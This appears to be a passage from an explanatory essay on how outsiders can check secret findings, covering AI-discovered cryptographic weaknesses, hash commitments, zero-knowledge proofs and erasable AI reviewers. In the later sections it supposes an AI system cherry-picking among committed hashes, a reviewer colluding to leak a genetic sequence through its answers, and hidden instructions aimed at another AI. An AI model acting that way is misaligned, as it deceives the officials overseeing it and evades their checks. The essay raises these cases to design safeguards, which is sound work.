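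Outsiders can check a finding much more thoroughly when it is published. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could describe them openly. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some newer encryption, and independent cryptographers soon said the attack was not practical.

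Nobody outside could do this for the secret findings. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Rumours had already spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply that week. Secrecy may have protected the public from criminals, but it also left people guessing about the danger.

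In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. He wants NIST, the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. The NSA is probably the country's best-qualified reviewer, but it is also the main US code-breaking agency, so it could benefit if other countries kept using a weak algorithm.

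### Careful disclosure, or a halt to research

*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement did not mention a pause. According to Reuters, the NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and whether to require companies to show it any significant finding first.

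VandeHei writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Leaving the attack unfinished would prevent anyone from stealing a working version.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, disagrees with this approach. She supports careful disclosure, especially when engineers need time to fix a system, but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that cryptographers trust an algorithm because it has survived years of attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument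 does not depend on that.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her approvingly in their statement, even though both had reportedly stopped the work by then. On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided more clearly with the government, saying it was right to decide who sees what and when.

Whether a pause helps depends on how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could too. In that case, a pause mainly keeps defenders ignorant. But if other countries are years behind, a pause gives everyone time to replace the old algorithms before a complete attack exists. The people best placed to judge this know the findings but are not publishing them.

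Goldwasser's argument is weaker for the health ministry. Engineers already have replacements for the weak algorithms, and many people will get them through an automatic update. A country that learned of a new way to cause an outbreak might need months or years to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone.

### A fingerprint now and the text later

The easiest way to hold someone to an explanation they keep secret is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint here. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to recover the text from its fingerprint or find a second text with the same one. A company can therefore publish the fingerprint of a secret document today and the document itself in two years, and anyone can check that they match.

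In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Most of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic published hashes of documents about some of them and promised to release the documents later. The December statement contained no hash. Adding one would have taken the companies almost no effort and given an attacker no useful information.

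A hash commitment proves that the claimant had the exact text when it published the hash. It doesn't prove that the text is true or that it gives the real reasons. If the ministry's AI system gave officials a hash with its recommendation, they would have no more reason to believe the advice that day. But the system could no longer change its explanation after hearing the scientists' objections, and an auditor could hold it to the original years later.

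A hash can give away the secret if the text behind it is easy to guess. Suppose the secret was which two published papers to combine, and a hostile reader had a list of 10,000 candidates. That makes about 50 million pairs, and if the wording was predictable, an ordinary computer could hash every pair within minutes and find the match. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing it prevents this. A dishonest system could also submit hashes of ten different explanations and later reveal whichever one later events best supported, so the ministry should accept only one hash for each recommendation. Somebody other than the developer should keep the sealed text, because the hash is useless if the text is lost.

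Commitments themselves rely on cryptography, which is awkward when two companies have found some of it to be weak and won't say which. It is somewhat reassuring that one of the post-quantum standards they call unaffected is built on ordinary hash functions, since commitments can be built on those too.

### Marbles and warheads

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a sceptic immediately, without anyone revealing the secret. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston explain the idea with marbles.

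Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 30. She secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, and then counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in each, as he would have if the cups had held 12 marbles and the buckets 88, so he learns nothing about the number in the cups.

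If the cups actually held 30 and 40, Alice could put 70 in one bucket and 60 in the other and hope that Bob paired each bucket with the cup she wanted. Half the time he would pair them the other way and count 90 and 110. If they repeated the test with freshly filled buckets, her chance of escaping detection every time would be less than one in a thousand after ten tests and less than one in a million after twenty.

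Glaser and his colleagues wanted to solve a similar problem in disarmament. Inspectors need to know that a warhead a country offers to dismantle is real, but the country won't let them learn its design. Under their proposal, inspectors would compare the warhead with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through each and counting how many reached an array of detectors. Because those counts would normally reveal something about the design, the country would load the detectors in advance with secret counts, like the marbles in Alice's buckets, so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. The inspectors would choose which set of detectors to use with which object. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and two colleagues tested this on metal cubes, and the equipment detected when the arrangements differed.

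The test shows only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, a matching fake will pass, so inspectors must confirm the reference is real some other way, such as by picking it themselves from a deployed missile. They also need special equipment and the country's cooperation. The ministry could not use this kind of comparison, because it has no reference outbreak method and should not want one.

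### Google's proof about quantum attacks

Google has used a more flexible kind of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a program ran on secret data and gave a particular result. In March 2026 its researchers estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic components, could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin in minutes. No machine that large existed then. The researchers would normally have published their quantum circuits, the sequences of operations the attack requires, but decided this would be irresponsible.

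Instead, they wrote a program that ran a secret circuit on thousands of randomly chosen inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and operations. They then published a proof that the circuit had passed. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit, and a circuit that was wrong on even 1% of inputs would almost certainly have failed. The estimate of a few minutes also depends on Google's assumptions about how fast and reliable future hardware will be, which the proof does not cover.

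The proof also depended on the checking program being correct. A few weeks later the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in the program and used them to produce a false proof that it had a better circuit than Google's. Google fixed the bugs, which had not affected its estimate. Outsiders could find the program's mistakes because it was public, even though the circuit was secret.

Anthropic and OpenAI could probably prove some findings more simply. If they had completely broken an algorithm, outsiders could create new secret keys and challenge the companies to recover them. Recovering the keys would be convincing and would not reveal the method. The July attack on a weaker version of HAWK takes only a few hours to run, so such a test would be practical.

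The attack on reduced AES is harder to demonstrate because its speed-up is subtler. For a finding like that, a company could write a mathematical proof that a computer can check, then prove in zero knowledge that it passed the check. Human experts would still have to read the theorem's exact statement, because a small change in wording can turn an important result into a trivial one.

Merely stating that a particular algorithm is weak can be dangerous, because attackers learn where to look. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard. A company could instead prove that at least one of ten listed algorithms is weaker than people think, without revealing which, but engineers would then have to prepare to replace all ten.

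### Whether AI advice can carry a proof

Some AI models can already prove that their answers are correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Goldwasser and two colleagues trained a small model to find the largest number that divides two others and to prove its answer correct. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6. It divides both, and any number that divides both must also divide their difference, which is 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. With the best training method, the model gave a valid proof about 96% of the time.

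When the proof fails, the user can reject the answer. This is much more useful than knowing that a model is right 96% of the time on average, since the user can infer little from that about a particular answer. But these proofs were not secret, and the method needs a checker that can recognise a correct proof. Nobody has a program that can check whether a laboratory should close, or even whether a modified virus would spread between people.

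The ministry's system might be able to prove a narrower claim. Suppose that, like the Microsoft researchers, it had found a genetic sequence that got past DNA-screening software, and that another program predicted the sequence would still produce a working toxin. Because both results come from computer programs, the system could in principle prove them in zero knowledge, without revealing the sequence. The proof would not show that the toxin worked in reality.

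A proof can also show which model produced a piece of advice. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang took under 15 minutes to produce a zero-knowledge proof that a 13-billion-parameter language model had performed its calculation correctly. The method keeps the model's parameters secret. Leading models are much larger and may reason at much greater length, so proofs for them would take more computation. Such a proof could show the ministry that no intruder had changed the answer and that the developer had not quietly substituted a cheaper model, but it would not show whether the right model had misread a paper.

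Other researchers want to extend this approach to questions that need human judgement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, describes a debate in which one AI breaks its argument into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that an honest AI can win under certain conditions, including that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. The ministry's virologist might then need to judge only one disputed claim instead of reading the whole method. However, the result is still theoretical, and the disputed claim could be the dangerous step.

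### A reviewer that forgets

A human reviewer can't unlearn a method for causing an outbreak, but the ministry can erase an AI reviewer. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues explored this idea for commerce in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024). Buyers can't tell whether information is worth its price without reading it, and once they have read it, they no longer need to pay. In their simulated marketplace, AI agents read information on a buyer's behalf, decided whether to buy it, and forgot whatever they did not buy.

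Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed a more general version in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025). The parties agree on a model they all trust, give it their secrets in a closed environment, and strictly limit what it can output. The model keeps no memory afterwards. It can handle questions that nobody could write as a precise calculation, but the parties give up mathematical certainty and have to trust the model's judgement.

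The ministry could have an AI reviewer read the system's reasons on an isolated machine and return one of four verdicts: the method would work, would probably work, would not work, or the reviewer cannot tell. The ministry would then erase the reviewer's working memory and keep the original reasons sealed, so no human would have to learn the method.

A single answer chosen from four options can reveal very little. But DNA also has four letters, so a reviewer secretly cooperating with someone outside could use a series of answers to pass on a genetic sequence, one letter per answer. The ministry should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how many it asks.

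An AI reviewer has some advantages over a virologist besides secrecy. Officials could first test it on hundreds of made-up warnings, some sound and some unsound, and measure how many of the unsound ones it caught. They could also use several reviewers without telling the secret to more people. With one reviewer that catches 80% of unsound claims, an approved claim has a 68% chance of being sound. If the ministry also requires approval from a second, equally good reviewer, that chance rises to 91% if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but stays at 68% if they make exactly the same mistakes. Models from different developers might share fewer mistakes, but they are trained on much of the same published science.

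The reviewer could also be easier to manipulate than a virologist. The system writes the text that the reviewer reads, and it could include hidden instructions or an argument designed to persuade another AI. Officials could not easily notice this, since they would not see the text. If the reviewer approved a false warning, nobody could ask it why, because it would no longer exist. The ministry could repeat the review later if it kept the sealed text and an exact copy of the reviewer from before the review. A hash would show whether the text had changed.

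Erasing the reviewer may also leave copies in the machine's logs or backups, so the ministry would need someone other than the developer to check. Destroying the machine's storage would be the safest option, and it would cost little compared with closing a laboratory.

### Facts that a proof can establish, and decisions that it cannot

The December announcements contained several claims, and these methods would help with only some of them.

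| Claim | Could outsiders check it without learning the attack? |
|---|---|
| The companies had a written account of the weaknesses by 5 December | Yes, later, if they had published a hash |
| An algorithm in use is weaker than people thought | Probably, with a challenge or a zero-knowledge proof |
| The weaknesses pose no immediate threat | Only in part, because this depends on what attackers know and how much computing power they have |
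| Keeping the methods secret does more good than harm | No |

The last claim depends on how fast engineers can replace the old algorithms, how soon someone else will find the weaknesses, and how much harm the uncertainty does in the meantime. People who knew every detail of the attack could still disagree about these questions, as the bird flu board did about Fouchier's paper. A zero-knowledge proof would let people argue about secrecy without also arguing about whether the weakness was real.

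The ministry's AI system is also making more than one claim. Even if a reviewer were 99% sure that the method would cause an outbreak, officials would still need to know whether the planned experiments were likely to lead anyone to it, whether the scientists could drop one experiment instead of closing the laboratory, and whether another country would do the same work anyway. Much of this has little to do with the secret method, so the system should be able to discuss it openly.

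A proof could make a bad recommendation more persuasive. A system trying to get the laboratory closed for some other reason could prove that a dangerous method exists and let officials assume that closing the laboratory is the right response. Before accepting a proof, officials should write down exactly what it would establish and which parts of the recommendation would still depend on trusting the system.
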